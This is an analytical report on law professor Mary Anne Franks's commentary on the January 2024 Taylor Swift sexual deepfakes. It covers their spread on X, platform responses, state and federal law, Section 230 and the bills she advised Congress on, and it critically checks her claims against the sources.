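# Mary Anne Franks on the Taylor Swift deepfakes of January 2024

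## The images, the platforms and the law in January 2024

In the last week of January 2024, sexual deepfakes of the American singer Taylor Swift spread across X, the social media platform formerly called Twitter. A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI so that a real person appears to do or say something they did not. Sexual deepfakes are a type of nonconsensual intimate imagery, which means sexual or nude images of an identifiable person, whether authentic or fabricated, that others share without that person's consent.

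Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, had worked on the law of image-based sexual abuse for more than a decade when the Swift deepfakes appeared. She is also president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative (CCRI), a US nonprofit that campaigns against such abuse. She used the episode to explain what she thought was wrong with US law and platforms' incentives, and she advised Congress on both that spring.

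### From a message board to X

At least one of the images had been online for more than two weeks before it went viral. Ben Decker, founder of the threat intelligence group Memetica, dated it to January 6 or earlier in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *X has paused some Taylor Swift searches as deepfake explicit images* (2024). Graphika, a company that analyzes social networks, traced the images from the message board 4chan, where they appeared in early January, to the messaging app Telegram and then to X, according to Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says*. Their creators were still unknown on January 26.

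The images reached a mass audience on Wednesday, January 24. One post from a verified account drew more than 45 million views and 24,000 reposts and stayed up for about 17 hours, according to The Verge's *Trolls have flooded X with graphic Taylor Swift AI fakes* (2024). X removed it on Thursday. Taipei Times (2024) put the views at 47 million, while NBC New York's *AI-generated nude images of Taylor Swift went viral on X* reported 27 million in 19 hours. The outlets may have checked at different times or counted different posts. X also counts each display of a post as a view, so these figures don't measure how many people saw the images.

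The images kept spreading after the post was taken down. Other accounts had already copied them, and new fakes followed. In some regions, X listed "Taylor Swift AI" among its trending topics, which led still more users to look for them. Some of the images also reached Facebook and other platforms.

Swift's fans organized faster than X did. They posted concert clips and ordinary photographs under the hashtag #ProtectTaylorSwift to bury the fakes, and they reported the accounts that shared them. In *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Show What's Coming Next In Gender and Tech*, Aboulafia and Torek (2024), two former legal fellows at CCRI, credited this mass reporting with most of the removals. NBC New York more cautiously attributed that claim to the fans. If the fans were right, the episode is poor evidence that X's reporting system worked, because the average victim has no such following, as Fortune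 (2024) pointed out.

X's *Non-consensual nudity policy* (2021), which was still on its help pages in April 2024, banned images that put a person's face on someone else's nude body, and X said it would immediately and permanently suspend the original poster. The policy was weaker on reporting. Anyone could report certain kinds of image, such as photographs taken up a person's skirt, but manipulated images were not among them, and X warned that it might need to hear from the person depicted, or a representative such as a lawyer, before it acted on those. Read literally, the policy could give one message from Swift's lawyer more weight than any number of reports from fans. X's *Non-consensual nudity policy* (2026) now names AI-generated media and lets anyone report it.

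Enforcement also takes people, because X allows consensual pornography and its moderators have to judge quickly whether the person in an image agreed to it. By January 2024 X had reportedly laid off around 80% of the engineers who worked on trust and safety, according to Popular Science's *AI-generated Taylor Swift porn deepfakes ran rampant on X*. Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning* argued that X had no strong policies, no dedicated teams and no capacity for rapid enforcement. That overstates the gap in the written rules, though a 17-hour delay is hard to reconcile with a promise of immediate suspension.

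Over the weekend of January 27 and 28, X blocked searches for Swift's name. The Philadelphia Inquirer found that on Monday a user could still get results by putting the name in quotation marks. Joe Benarroch, X's head of business operations, called the block temporary and cautious, and X lifted it that evening, according to South China Morning Post's *X lifts ban on Taylor Swift searches*. Popular Science reported that the spread of the images slowed only after the block. Fortune objected that the block penalized the victim by hiding Swift's real work along with the fakes.

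On Friday, January 26, White House press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre called the images "alarming" and said that platforms should enforce their own rules and Congress should consider legislation, as reported by Sink (2024) in *White House deplores 'alarming' sexually-explicit AI-generated images of Taylor Swift*.

### Microsoft and its image tool

The technology news site 404 Media had reported that members of the Telegram group often used Designer, a free Microsoft program that generates images from text. Microsoft told GeekWire that the origin of the Swift images was unclear but that it had strengthened its safety systems "out of extreme caution." It then added protections to Designer, which 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* presented as a response to its own reporting. That headline goes further than the evidence, because DT Next's *Microsoft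 introduces more protections to AI tool that created Taylor Swift deepfakes* reported that Microsoft's investigation could not confirm that anyone had used Designer to make the images on X.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told NBC that the situation was "alarming and terrible" and that "we have to act." GeekWire noted that it was unclear whether he meant Microsoft's part in this case or deepfakes in general. Microsoft responded more fully on February 13 in *Combating abusive AI-generated content* (2024), which does not mention Swift. The company committed to safer design, to removing abusive content from its own consumer services, and to technical marks that record where an image came from, and it supported new legislation. Such marks help viewers tell a fabricated picture from a photograph, but they do less for someone in Swift's position, because people kept sharing the images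 even though news reports called them fake from the first day.

### Franks's work before the episode

Before deepfakes, Franks worked on the sharing of authentic intimate images, which the press usually called "revenge porn." In 2013, the year she helped to found CCRI, she drafted the first model criminal statute on it in the United States, a text that legislators could copy or adapt. George Washington Law School's *Mary Anne Franks*, her faculty profile, describes it as the template for multiple state laws and for pending federal legislation. Her curriculum vitae, published by George Washington Law School (2024), adds that she has helped legislators in more than 30 states and the District of Columbia to draft or evaluate bills, or has testified on them. She also served as reporter for a 2018 uniform act on civil remedies, meaning a victim's right to sue for money or a court order.

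By 2019 she was also writing about fabricated images. That year she and Ari Waldman, also a legal scholar, published "Sex, Lies, and Videotape: Deep Fakes and Free Speech Delusions" in the *Maryland Law Review*. Any American law that restricts the sharing of images has to survive a First Amendment challenge, and between 2017 and 2021 Franks was the primary drafter of briefs defending state laws on nonconsensual pornography before high courts in Vermont, Texas, Illinois, Minnesota and Indiana.

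In 2019 CCRI proposed the term "digital forgeries" for realistic fabricated depictions of real people. Franks drafted a model statute on these as well, which included a version of the answer she later gave reporters who called about Swift. Illinois legislators used the statute as the template for a bill introduced in February 2023. In July of that year Illinois extended its existing civil remedy for authentic images to cover sexual deepfakes.

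### What the law covered

Legal protection in January 2024 depended on whether an image was authentic and which state's law applied. Every state except Massachusetts and South Carolina had a law against sharing authentic intimate images without consent, but the details varied a good deal. New York, for example, required proof of intent to harm the person depicted. Many of these laws were also based on privacy. They applied when someone had exposed a real body, or a real moment that the person had reason to think would stay private, and a fabricated image exposes neither. In *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Highlight the Need for New Legal Protections* (Burga, 2024), Carrie Goldberg, a New York lawyer who represents victims, described deepfakes as "sort of filling in that gap."

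Far fewer states had laws on deepfakes. Burga counted ten with criminal laws against them, including Virginia and Texas. Platformer also reported ten, but described them as states with deepfake legislation of any kind. Platformer's description is safer, because a state could legislate without creating a crime, as Illinois did when it gave victims a right to sue.

Federal law offered one remedy, but it was poorly suited to deepfakes. When Congress renewed the Violence Against Women Act in 2022, it gave people the right to sue anyone who disclosed an intimate image of them knowing that they had not consented, or recklessly disregarding whether they had. A successful plaintiff could recover actual losses or a fixed sum of $150,000, plus legal fees, and could ask the court to order the defendant to stop. Congress wrote the provision with authentic images in mind, and its definition of an intimate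 image does not mention fabricated ones. A plaintiff suing over a deepfake would first have had to persuade a judge that the law applied.

No federal statute made it a crime to share intimate images of an adult without consent, whether the images were authentic or fabricated. Pending bills included the Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act, which had been in a House committee since May 2023.

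Even a good law would have been hard to enforce against the people who made and first posted the Swift images, because they were anonymous. Adam Dodge, who runs a training company on technology-enabled abuse, told Burga that the police lack the training and staff to pursue such people. X, by contrast, was easy to find and could take the images down, but Section 230 was an obstacle to suing it.

### How Section 230 works

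Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A print newspaper that publishes a defamatory letter from a reader can lose a lawsuit over it, as can the reader. If the reader posts the same letter on X, the person it defames can sue the reader but not X.

A court applying the rule asks whether the defendant runs an online service, whether someone else supplied the harmful material, and whether the claim faults the defendant for publishing it, which includes failing to take it down. If all three answers are yes, the case against the service normally ends there, often before the plaintiff can obtain any of the company's internal documents. In Swift's case, all three answers appear to be yes for X. Users posted the images, and the complaint would have been that X left them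 up.

In 1997 a federal appeals court held in *Zeran v. America Online* that Section 230 still protects a company after a victim has told it about the material, and other courts largely followed. Under that reading, X faced no more liability in the post's seventeenth hour online than in its first. A separate part of Section 230 protects services that remove material in good faith, so X could have deleted the post within minutes without much legal risk.

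Franks had argued for years that courts had stretched Section 230 too far. The title of her 2017 essay on the *Zeran* decision, "Moral Hazard on Stilts," refers to the economists' term for people taking more risks because someone else bears the consequences. In 2022 she was the primary drafter of a brief in *Gonzalez v. Google* that urged the Supreme Court to reject the lower courts' reading of the provision, which in her view gave technology companies almost limitless immunity. The Court decided the case in May 2023 without ruling on Section 230.

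The protection covers only material that comes from someone else. In January 2024 it was an open question whether a company could invoke it for a picture that its own AI tool had generated at a user's request. That question mattered more to Microsoft than to X. Some plaintiffs have also got past the protection by challenging the design of a product instead of the content on it. Goldberg used that argument against Omegle, an anonymous video chat site that closed in November 2023.

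The limit on Section 230 most relevant to nonconsensual intimate imagery is its exception for federal criminal law, which allows the federal government to prosecute an online service for a federal crime. There is no such exception for state law. Section 230 overrides any state law, criminal or civil, that conflicts with it by making a service liable for its users' posts, so state deepfake laws could be used against the person who posted an image but generally not the site that hosted it. Victims could not use the federal exception either, because courts have limited it to prosecutions and excluded private lawsuits, even those brought under federal law.

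A federal crime would therefore allow platforms to be prosecuted, which state laws could not do, but it would not make them automatically guilty. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the company itself had committed the offense, including any knowledge or intent that Congress required. In January 2024 there was no such federal offense for intimate images of adults, so the exception gave prosecutors nothing to enforce against X.

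## What Franks said in the first weeks

Franks's most detailed published comments on the episode appeared in Laurie Segall's *The Taylor Swift AI photos offer a terrifying warning* (2024), an opinion column that CNN ran on January 31, a week after the images spread on X. Segall, a technology journalist, also interviewed Franks for a podcast released the next day, the Center for Humane Technology's *Taylor Swift is Not Alone* (2024). Franks then spoke to ABC News for Saliba's *Pornographic deepfakes target women across the country* (2024), a video report posted on February 6. Two days later, Scientific American's *Tougher AI Policies Could Protect Taylor Swift—And Everyone Else—From Deepfakes* quoted Franks on what legislators should have done.

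None of the written coverage quotes Franks on how X handled the images. In the CNN column, Segall, not Franks, objected that X had made Swift "invisible" by blocking searches for her name. Ms. Magazine's *If It Can Happen to Taylor Swift, It Can Happen to Any of Us* (2024) names Franks as a supporter of a federal bill, but its attack on Section 230 is the magazine's own.

### The argument against requiring intent to harm

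Franks's main legal objection was to laws that make sharing an intimate image unlawful only if the sharer meant to harm the person depicted. She told Segall that this is "a very restrictive requirement," because people also share such images for sexual gratification, money, notoriety or social status. She said that laws requiring intent to harm "give all of those perpetrators a free pass."

The column gives no figures on how often people act from these other motives. Some evidence came three weeks later, when a sexual deepfake of the podcaster Bobbi Althoff spread on X. Users offered a link to the video in exchange for comments and reposts, a researcher told Saliba (2024), in *Podcaster Bobbi Althoff is the latest target of explicit deepfakes*, and the trend drew more than 6.5 million views. Those users wanted engagement, and most had presumably never met Althoff. Saliba also described websites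 with hundreds of thousands of paying members, whose owners have an obvious financial motive.

The same article repeats what Franks had earlier told ABC about the effects on victims. She mentioned depression, anxiety and economic costs, because further harassment leads many victims to pay for security systems or change how they get to work or school. Victims bear those costs whether the person who posted the image hated them or wanted followers.

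Franks had been making this case about New York for years. When the state passed its law in 2019, she told a reporter that the Internet Association, a lobbying group for companies such as Google and Facebook, had long insisted on intent-to-harm language. Crooked Timber's *Yeah Sorta* (2019) quotes the coverage. She attributed this insistence to the companies' fear of lawsuits over images they hosted, though the reporter noted that Section 230 already protected them.

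In the same year, Franks and Danielle Citron, a legal scholar who also works with CCRI, welcomed the New York law in *Evaluating New York's "Revenge Porn" Law* (2019) but wrote that it "falls short" because it does not treat the problem as one of sexual privacy. If the wrong lies in exposing someone sexually without her consent, the perpetrator's motive should not decide whether it was a crime.

### New York's statutes and the Swift images

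Segall used New York as her example because Swift might be able to bring a case there as a resident. The criminal statute, set out in the New York State Senate's *Unlawful dissemination or publication of an intimate image*, makes it a misdemeanor to share an intimate image of an identifiable person "with intent to cause harm to the emotional, financial or physical welfare" of that person. Prosecutors must also prove that the defendant knew, or reasonably should have known, that the person had not consented.

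Suppose a New Yorker reposted one of the Swift images to gain followers. Prosecutors could easily prove that he shared it and that it depicted Swift. They could also show that he should have known she had not consented, since the news coverage made that plain. But the case would probably fail on intent, because New York's penal law treats a result as intended only if causing it was the person's conscious objective. Knowing that Swift would be hurt, or not caring, would not be enough. Prosecutors could still win if his caption or messages also showed malice, because the statute does not require harm to be his only aim. "Free pass" is therefore accurate for someone who wanted only attention, but too strong for someone who also wanted to hurt her.

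The Swift images might also fall outside the statute if they don't count as realistic. The statute covers images "created or altered by digitization" and defines digitization as altering an image "in a realistic manner." Saliba wrote that anyone who saw the Swift images could tell they were fabricated. *Swift Justice* (Frazier, 2024) reports that Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, had a similar hunch. A defense lawyer could argue that an obvious fake is not realistic, though a court might reply that a picture can look realistic without fooling anyone.

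New York legislators could have dropped the intent requirement, but the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S1042A* (2023) kept the intent-to-harm wording when it extended the criminal statute to deepfakes. The bill became law on September 29, 2023, according to BillTrack50's *NY S01042* (2023), less than four months before the Swift images spread.

Segall's account of New York law leaves out a civil statute that does not require proof of intent to harm. Section 52-c of the state's civil rights law, in the New York State Senate's *Private right of action for unlawful dissemination or publication*, lets the subject of a sexual deepfake sue anyone who shared it and knew, or should have known, that the subject had not consented. A disclaimer that the material is fake is no defense, and a successful plaintiff can recover damages and legal fees. On PBS on February 3, Segall again said that Swift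 would have to prove intent to harm in New York, without separating criminal cases from civil ones (transcript by Yang, Young and colleagues, *Pressure grows on Congress to take action against deepfake pornography*).

But section 52-c defines the material it covers as part of an "audio visual work," which fits a video better than a still picture. Section 52-b, in New York State Senate's *Private right of action for unlawful dissemination or publication* (2024), does cover stills, but to win damages under it, a plaintiff must show that the defendant acted to harass, annoy or alarm her, and that the image "was taken" when she could reasonably expect it to stay private. The second condition makes little sense for a software-generated picture. A New Yorker who shared a still deepfake for attention might therefore escape all three provisions. This supports Franks's complaint, even though the state's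 law is less uniform than Segall suggested.

A bill in New York's 2025–26 session would remove the requirement. Intentionally sharing an intimate image without consent would be a misdemeanor, and intent to harm or to profit would make it a felony, according to BillTrack50. Under the bill, the man who reposted a Swift image for followers would be guilty of the misdemeanor. The bill had not become law when LegiList's *S 7202* recorded its latest action, on March 11, 2026.

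### Swift's lawyers and the average victim

Franks also argued that the law works differently for people without money. "Someone like Taylor Swift has lawyers and someone who can help do this," she told Segall, referring to tracing a perpetrator, but "your average victim is not going to have any assistance." She told Scientific American that Swift might make some progress by suing.

Segall wrote that Swift would have to find the perpetrators before filing criminal charges. Police and prosecutors are supposed to do both, although Adam Dodge, the trainer on technology-enabled abuse, told Burga that many victims have to figure out on their own how to get the images removed. In a civil case, the victim does have to identify the perpetrator. She typically has to sue an unnamed defendant, persuade a judge to let her demand the account's records from the platform, and then demand records from the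 internet provider. She pays a lawyer throughout and may still find only a throwaway email address.

Two law professors whom Frazier consulted, Wayne Unger and Michael Goodyear, agreed that Swift's wealth and profile gave her a better chance than other victims. The available claims were still weak. Swift probably did not own the copyright in the photographs used to train the AI systems, and a claim over the use of her likeness would generally require a commercial purpose. Goldman said that most privacy claims fail when an image is inauthentic and that defamation requires viewers to believe it. He saw more promise in a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, though he warned that such claims are generally hard to win. Goodyear added that a lawsuit could draw more attention to the images.

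Frazier concluded that Swift probably had no viable claim under existing law. If that is right, Franks's comparison overstated how much the legal system would help even a billionaire. Rebecca Delfino, a professor at Loyola Law School, said that Swift would never get all the images removed, whatever resources she devoted to it, according to LMU Newsroom's *The Taylor Swift Deepfakes Were Awful*.

Caryn Marjorie's experience partly tests Franks's argument. Marjorie, a social media influencer, told Scientific American that her fans had alerted her to sexual deepfakes of her about a month earlier. She repeatedly reported the account posting them, but it stayed online. "I didn't get the same treatment as Taylor Swift," she said.

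This is one person's story, and it fits Franks's view that the outcome depends on who the victim is, but it does not show that lawyers make the difference. Reporting an account is free, and the advantages Marjorie lacked were Swift's many fans and worldwide press coverage. Even a large following may not be enough. Althoff had more than 7 million followers on TikTok, and copies of the fake video were still on X 12 hours after her name began trending.

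### Whether earlier laws would have helped

Franks told Scientific American that the response was "too little, too late." She said "we might not be in this position" if legislators had acted years earlier, when advocates were warning that the technology would lead to this kind of abuse. She named the Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act, which included criminal and civil penalties, as one bill that could help.

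There had been earlier warnings, including Franks's own work from 2019. *Blame Lawmakers, Not AI, for Failing to Prevent Fake Explicit Images* (2024), from the technology think tank ITIF, pointed to a fake pornographic video of the actor Gal Gadot that circulated in 2018 and a 2019 study that found 96 percent of online deepfakes were pornographic. ITIF also blamed lawmakers.

It is much less certain that a law would have prevented the episode, and Franks did say "might." The NYU Engelberg Center's *Unless You Live in One of Five States*, which describes work that law students did for CCRI in 2022–23, reports that victims and prosecutors had made minimal use of the existing state deepfake laws. But those laws generally could not be used against platforms, so they are a poor guide to what a federal crime would have achieved.

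Amir Ghavi, lead counsel on AI at the law firm Fried Frank, doubted that a federal crime would solve the problem, because prosecutors would still have to work out whom to charge. He told Scientific American that the makers of such images were highly unlikely to identify themselves, and that forensic analysis cannot always establish which software produced an image. This is a serious obstacle to punishing whoever made the Swift images, but it matters less for the people who spread them. Some used accounts they could be expected to care about losing, such as the verified account behind the post that went viral on X. People who share images for notoriety or status also have a reason to be recognizable, which makes them easier to deter than an anonymous maker.

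Enforcing a law would still take money and staff. Sarita Schoenebeck, a professor of information at the University of Michigan, told Frazier that enforcement would be harder than passing a law, because cases of sexual harm are often slow and traumatic for victims even when the harm happens offline.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had warned that overly broad laws could apply to journalists who report on deepfakes and satirists who use them. Scientific American printed no response from Franks, but she set out her First Amendment analysis for Congress that spring. New York's exemptions are one answer to the ACLU's concern. The criminal statute exempts images shared for "a legitimate public purpose," and section 52-c exempts newsworthy or political work, commentary and criticism. Section 52-c adds that sexual material is not newsworthy merely because it depicts a public figure.

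An intent-to-harm requirement also gives journalists some protection, because they rarely publish a picture to injure the person in it. Without the requirement, they would depend more on the exemptions, and a satirist might not learn whether one applied until after being sued.

### Predictions about politics and young men

Franks called women "canaries in the coal mine" for the abuse of AI. She told Scientific American that the targets would include politicians, world leaders and elections as well as teenage girls and Taylor Swift. The 96 percent figure supports her view that the first large-scale abuse was sexual. Her prediction about politics gained some support a little over a week after the sexual deepfakes went viral. Segall reported in Katie Couric Media's *What Taylor Swift’s Deepfake Porn Nightmare Says About the Growing Threat* that fabricated images on X then showed Swift endorsing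 Donald Trump and promoting election conspiracy theories.

Some legislators had already acted against political deepfakes. The NYU Engelberg Center described a Texas deepfake crime that applied only to videos of political candidates before an election. On that account, Texas protected politicians before it protected women. A sexual deepfake can humiliate its subject even when everyone knows it is fake, whereas a fake endorsement has to deceive voters to succeed.

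Franks also warned about "confused, resentful, angry young men," who she said were using these tools instead of learning "to deal in a healthy way with rejection." Segall turned this into a prediction about a new generation of abusers with a "my wish is AI's command" mentality. GW Law's *The Taylor Swift AI photos offer a terrifying warning* (2024) attributes a version of that phrase to Franks, but Segall presented it as a paraphrase and used a nearly identical one in her own voice for Katie Couric Media.

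There was already evidence that the tools had reached teenagers. Segall cited a New Jersey student who campaigned for legislation after someone made sexual deepfakes of her and her classmates. Such cases do not show that rejection was the motive, or that access to the tools changes how young men cope with rejection, and Franks offered no study on either point.

The warning also fits poorly with her argument about intent. A resentful young man who shares a deepfake of a girl because she rejected him probably means to hurt her, so an intent-to-harm law would cover him. If he makes the image and keeps it to himself, New York's criminal statute does not apply, whatever his motive, because it punishes only sharing.

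## What Franks advised Congress in spring 2024

Franks advised two House subcommittees that spring. The first held a hearing on deepfakes on March 12, and she contributed only in writing. The official transcript, *Addressing Real Harm Done by Deepfakes* (House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, 2024), shows that Representative Robert Garcia submitted her statement for the record, along with a TechCrunch article titled "Taylor Swift deepfake debacle was preventable." Ari Waldman, with whom she had written about deepfakes in 2019, was one of the four witnesses. Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, criticized X in his opening remarks for removing the Swift images so slowly.

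Franks cited the Swift images in *Written Statement of Dr. Mary Anne Franks* (2024) as an example of deepfakes going viral on social media. She wrote that users of 4chan and Telegram had made them with tools including Microsoft's image generator. Microsoft's investigation had not confirmed this, but her legal argument doesn't depend on it. She also warned that anyone could become a target, since a single photograph was now enough to make a realistic fake.

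### The case for a federal crime

Franks wanted a federal law with both criminal and civil penalties because she thought civil penalties alone would not be enough. A lawsuit usually begins after the image is online. Even a victim who wins damages and a court order may never get every copy removed, and many victims can't afford to sue. A criminal law might stop some people from sharing the image at all. Franks thought they would fear jail far more than "the remote and abstract possibility of being sued."

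Her evidence came from CCRI's own survey. The *2017 Nationwide Online Study of Nonconsensual Porn Victimization and Perpetration* (Eaton, Jacobs and Ruvalcaba, 2017) recruited 3,044 adults through Facebook advertisements between November 2016 and March 2017. The researchers set a quota for each state but warned that the sample did not represent the country. In the survey, 159 participants admitted knowingly sharing a sexually explicit image of someone without consent. The researchers asked them what might have stopped them and let them choose any number of 13 answers.

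Franks wrote that 60% of respondents had indicated that "harsh criminal penalties would have been the most effective deterrent." The survey doesn't show that, because respondents didn't rank the answers. The 60% refers to the 96 people who chose having to register as a sex offender. Prison came next with 88, and 74 chose being sued, which modestly supports her claim about jail. But only 73 chose a federal misdemeanor, so the survey gives no reason to think that one would deter more people than a lawsuit.

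The respondents also differed from the people who spread the Swift images. The survey did not ask about deepfakes, and the most common way of sharing was by text message. Six people cited likes, comments or reposts as a motive, and none cited money. About 79% said they were just sharing with friends and did not intend to hurt the person. This supports Franks's objection to rules that require intent to harm, although people who have done something wrong may make their motives sound better than they were.

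Franks was more cautious in a footnote. Quoting one of her own articles, she acknowledged that solid evidence of deterrence is "hard to come by" and that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity. On that view, a long sentence would do little to deter an anonymous poster who doesn't expect the police to find him.

State laws had not settled the question either. After 48 states had criminalized sharing intimate images without consent, Said and McNealey surveyed 713 young adults for *Nonconsensual Distribution of Intimate Images*. They found that perpetration was strongly related to having been a victim, risky online behavior and receiving unsolicited images. These findings help explain who shares such images, but to measure deterrence, researchers would need to compare behavior before and after a state changed its law.

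Franks also argued for a federal crime because it would prevent platforms from using Section 230 as a defense. That is true in a prosecution, but not in a victim's own lawsuit.

### The First Amendment and "fake" labels

American courts usually strike down a law that restricts speech because of its content, unless the speech falls into a recognized exception or the law passes a demanding test called strict scrutiny. Franks relied mainly on the exceptions. She wrote that defamation and fraud have long had less protection than other speech, and that laws against forgery, counterfeiting and impersonation have never faced serious constitutional objections. She accepted that parody and satire have considerable protection when nobody is likely to mistake them for the real thing.

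Those precedents all involve deception, so they fit the Swift images poorly. Franks offered two more for fakes that deceive no one. One was false light, a civil claim against someone who publicly portrays a person in a false and highly offensive way. The other was the federal ban on "morphed" child pornography, images that combine a real child's face with an adult's body.

Neither precedent settles the matter. Some states, including New York, do not recognize false light, and courts give legislators much more room to protect children than adults. But both show that the law can treat a fabricated image as harmful to the real person in it, which is the principle Franks needed.

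The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil liberties group, took the other approach when it endorsed the DEFIANCE Act on June 3. In a letter to the sponsors, the group accepted that the First Amendment protects much of this imagery and that the bill would therefore face strict scrutiny. It predicted that the bill would probably survive, because the harm was grave and the bill applied only to people who knew that the victim had not consented or recklessly disregarded whether she had. The group cited *Counterman v. Colorado*, in which the Supreme Court held in 2023 that recklessness is enough to punish someone for making threats. That ruling gives legislators less reason to think that the Constitution requires proof of intent to harm.

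Franks also wanted the law to specify that labeling a deepfake as fake is no defense. Her best reason was that labels do little to reduce the harm. Every visitor to the website MrDeepFakes can tell from its name that the videos are fabricated, yet people depicted in deepfakes report feeling exposed, humiliated and alienated from their own bodies. Labels also tend to disappear when other users copy an image, so a caption on the main Swift post would probably not have appeared on the copies.

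She added a third reason, the "illusory truth effect," in which people who repeatedly see false information become more likely to remember it as true. This seems less relevant to Swift, because a viewer who knows an image is fake can still use it to degrade her.

### Two bills and three actors

Franks compared two bills. The first was the Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act (H.R. 3106), which Representative Joe Morelle of New York introduced in May 2023. It had 58 cosponsors but never left the House Judiciary Committee, according to ProPublica's *H.R.3106* (2023). Franks called it the strongest bill on the subject so far. She was not neutral, since CCRI had worked on the bill with Morelle.

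The second was the DEFIANCE Act, which senators introduced on January 30, 2024 (Congressional Record, 2024), six days after the Swift images went viral. *The DEFIANCE Act of 2024* (2024), a summary from the office of Senator Dick Durbin, one of the lead sponsors, mentions the images. The bill used CCRI's term "digital forgery" and gave victims the right to sue within ten years of discovering the image or turning 18, whichever came later.

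Both bills built on the federal right to sue that Congress had created in 2022, but they treated the people and companies involved differently.

| | H.R. 3106 | DEFIANCE Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who makes a deepfake but never posts it | Not covered unless he threatens to disclose it | Victim can sue if he meant to distribute it, and perhaps even if he did not |
| Someone who posts it | Faces prosecution and a lawsuit | Faces a lawsuit only |
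| The platform | Could face prosecution, but Section 230 would normally block a victim's lawsuit | Section 230 would normally block a victim's lawsuit |

Descriptions of DEFIANCE conflict on whether it covers someone who makes a deepfake without intending to share it. Durbin's office listed two groups who could be liable: people who produced or possessed a forgery with intent to distribute it, and people who produced, distributed or received one while knowing that the victim had not consented or recklessly disregarding whether she had. The second group could include a student who made a deepfake of a classmate and kept it on his laptop. In June, the Center for Democracy & Technology said the bill covered makers only if they intended to disclose the image.

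Franks praised the DEFIANCE Act for covering solicitation, production and possession as well as distribution. It might apply to a man who paid someone else to make a deepfake and never shared it, while H.R. 3106 would not. Franks did not discuss this difference between the bills.

The man from the previous section who reposted a Swift image to gain followers could be prosecuted under H.R. 3106 or sued by Swift under DEFIANCE. To convict him, prosecutors would have to prove that he recklessly disregarded whether sharing the image would harm Swift physically, emotionally, financially or in her reputation. It would no longer be a defense that he only wanted attention. In her own suit, Swift would have to prove that he knew she had not consented or recklessly disregarded whether she had. This is easier because she would not have to prove anything about harm, but she would have to find him and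 pay for the case herself.

H.R. 3106 was also narrower than the minimum Franks recommended earlier in the same statement. That minimum would penalize anyone who intentionally distributes a realistic sexual image of an identifiable person without that person's consent, without requiring proof of recklessness about harm.

X's liability under H.R. 3106 is harder to predict. Security Boulevard's *Congress Responds to Deepfake Nudes* (2024) said in January that it was unclear whether the bill's remedies targeted people who post images, sites that host them, or both. Prosecutors could convict X only if hosting a user's post counted as disclosing it. They would also need evidence of what the company knew, such as user reports that its staff had read and ignored during the 17 hours the main post stayed up. Prosecutors could not have charged X under DEFIANCE, because it created no crime.

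Franks therefore recommended that Congress add a criminal penalty like the one in H.R. 3106 to DEFIANCE rather than choose between a broad civil law and a narrower criminal one. There was some political support for having both. Nancy Mace, the Republican who chaired the hearing, said she had filed a bill the previous week to criminalize sexual deepfakes and had cosponsored a civil bill by Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. That bill was presumably the House version of DEFIANCE, introduced on March 6, according to LegiScan's *US HB7569* (2024).

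Franks also urged Congress to pass the SHIELD Act, which would make it a crime to share authentic intimate images without consent. *H.R. 3686* (2023), the House version, required reckless disregard for the person's lack of consent. Without such a law, a defendant charged under a federal ban on deepfakes could escape conviction by raising a reasonable doubt about whether the image was fake.

### The argument about Section 230

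On April 11, Franks testified in person before another House subcommittee, about Section 230. Her *Written Testimony of Dr. Mary Anne Franks* (2024) mentions neither Swift nor deepfakes. She named Swift once during the hearing, in answer to a question, according to the transcript published by Tech Policy Press (Miller, 2024, *Transcript*).

Her argument began with why Congress passed Section 230. In 1991 a federal court ruled that CompuServe, an early online service that did not screen its users' posts, was not liable for a defamatory one. Four years later a New York court treated a competitor, Prodigy, as the publisher of its users' posts because it screened them. A company could therefore reduce its legal risk by not screening posts. Congress responded by protecting good-faith removal of content, under the heading "Protection for 'Good Samaritan' blocking and screening of offensive material."

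Franks traced the problem to the neighboring clause, (c)(1), which bars treating a service as a publisher. She argued that Congress meant this rule to cover claims like defamation, where being a publisher matters. Even then, she thought, a service could be liable as a distributor, as a bookstore can be if it knows or has reason to know it is selling defamatory material. Courts rejected that reading in *Zeran* and gave much the same protection to services that did nothing. Franks quoted Judge Frank Easterbrook, who observed in 2003 that companies could be expected to "take the do-nothing option," because precautions cost money and bring no legal advantage.

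She proposed two changes to (c)(1). The first would replace "information" with "speech," so that companies could no longer use the clause to defend things like illegal gun sales or credit card transactions. That change would probably make little difference to Swift, because a platform would have a good argument that an image is speech. The second would remove protection from a service that "intentionally encourages, solicits, or generates revenue from the speech," or shows deliberate indifference to the harm it causes.

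Representative Ann Kuster asked how the deliberate-indifference standard would help survivors of sexual abuse. Franks replied that someone in Swift's position could "hold X potentially accountable" for doing nothing while the images got 27 million views. That was the lowest published count, and X did remove the main post after 17 hours. A court would have to decide whether that delay was deliberate indifference, which her proposed amendment does not define. In cases about harassment at school, the Supreme Court has asked whether officials who knew of the harassment responded in a clearly unreasonable way. The mass reporting by Swift's fans would help show that X knew about the images.

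Franks also described the standard in different ways. She told Representative Debbie Dingell that a platform should lose protection if it "should have knowledge" of harmful content and does nothing. A platform can be careless without being deliberately indifferent, so this version would expose many more companies to lawsuits.

The revenue test might go further and remove protection from platforms funded by advertising, even when they had moderated carefully. X sells advertising alongside its users' posts, so a court could conclude that it generates revenue from almost all of them. The outcome would depend largely on whether courts read "intentionally" as applying to revenue too.

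Losing the protection of Section 230 would not make X liable. Franks wrote that critics often confuse losing immunity with being liable, and that a plaintiff would still have to prove that the company had done something unlawful. Swift's claims under existing law were weak. Her best chance of suing X would have been for Congress to amend Section 230 and also pass something like the DEFIANCE Act, which would have given her a new claim if courts treated hosting an image as disclosing it. Either change alone would have done little for a lawsuit against X. Franks did not connect her two sets of recommendations in this way.

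Franks told the subcommittee that if an AI company's program produces a new image, the company has supplied the content itself and should get no protection under the existing law. She still wanted Congress to say so explicitly, because courts had previously extended the law further than its text allowed.

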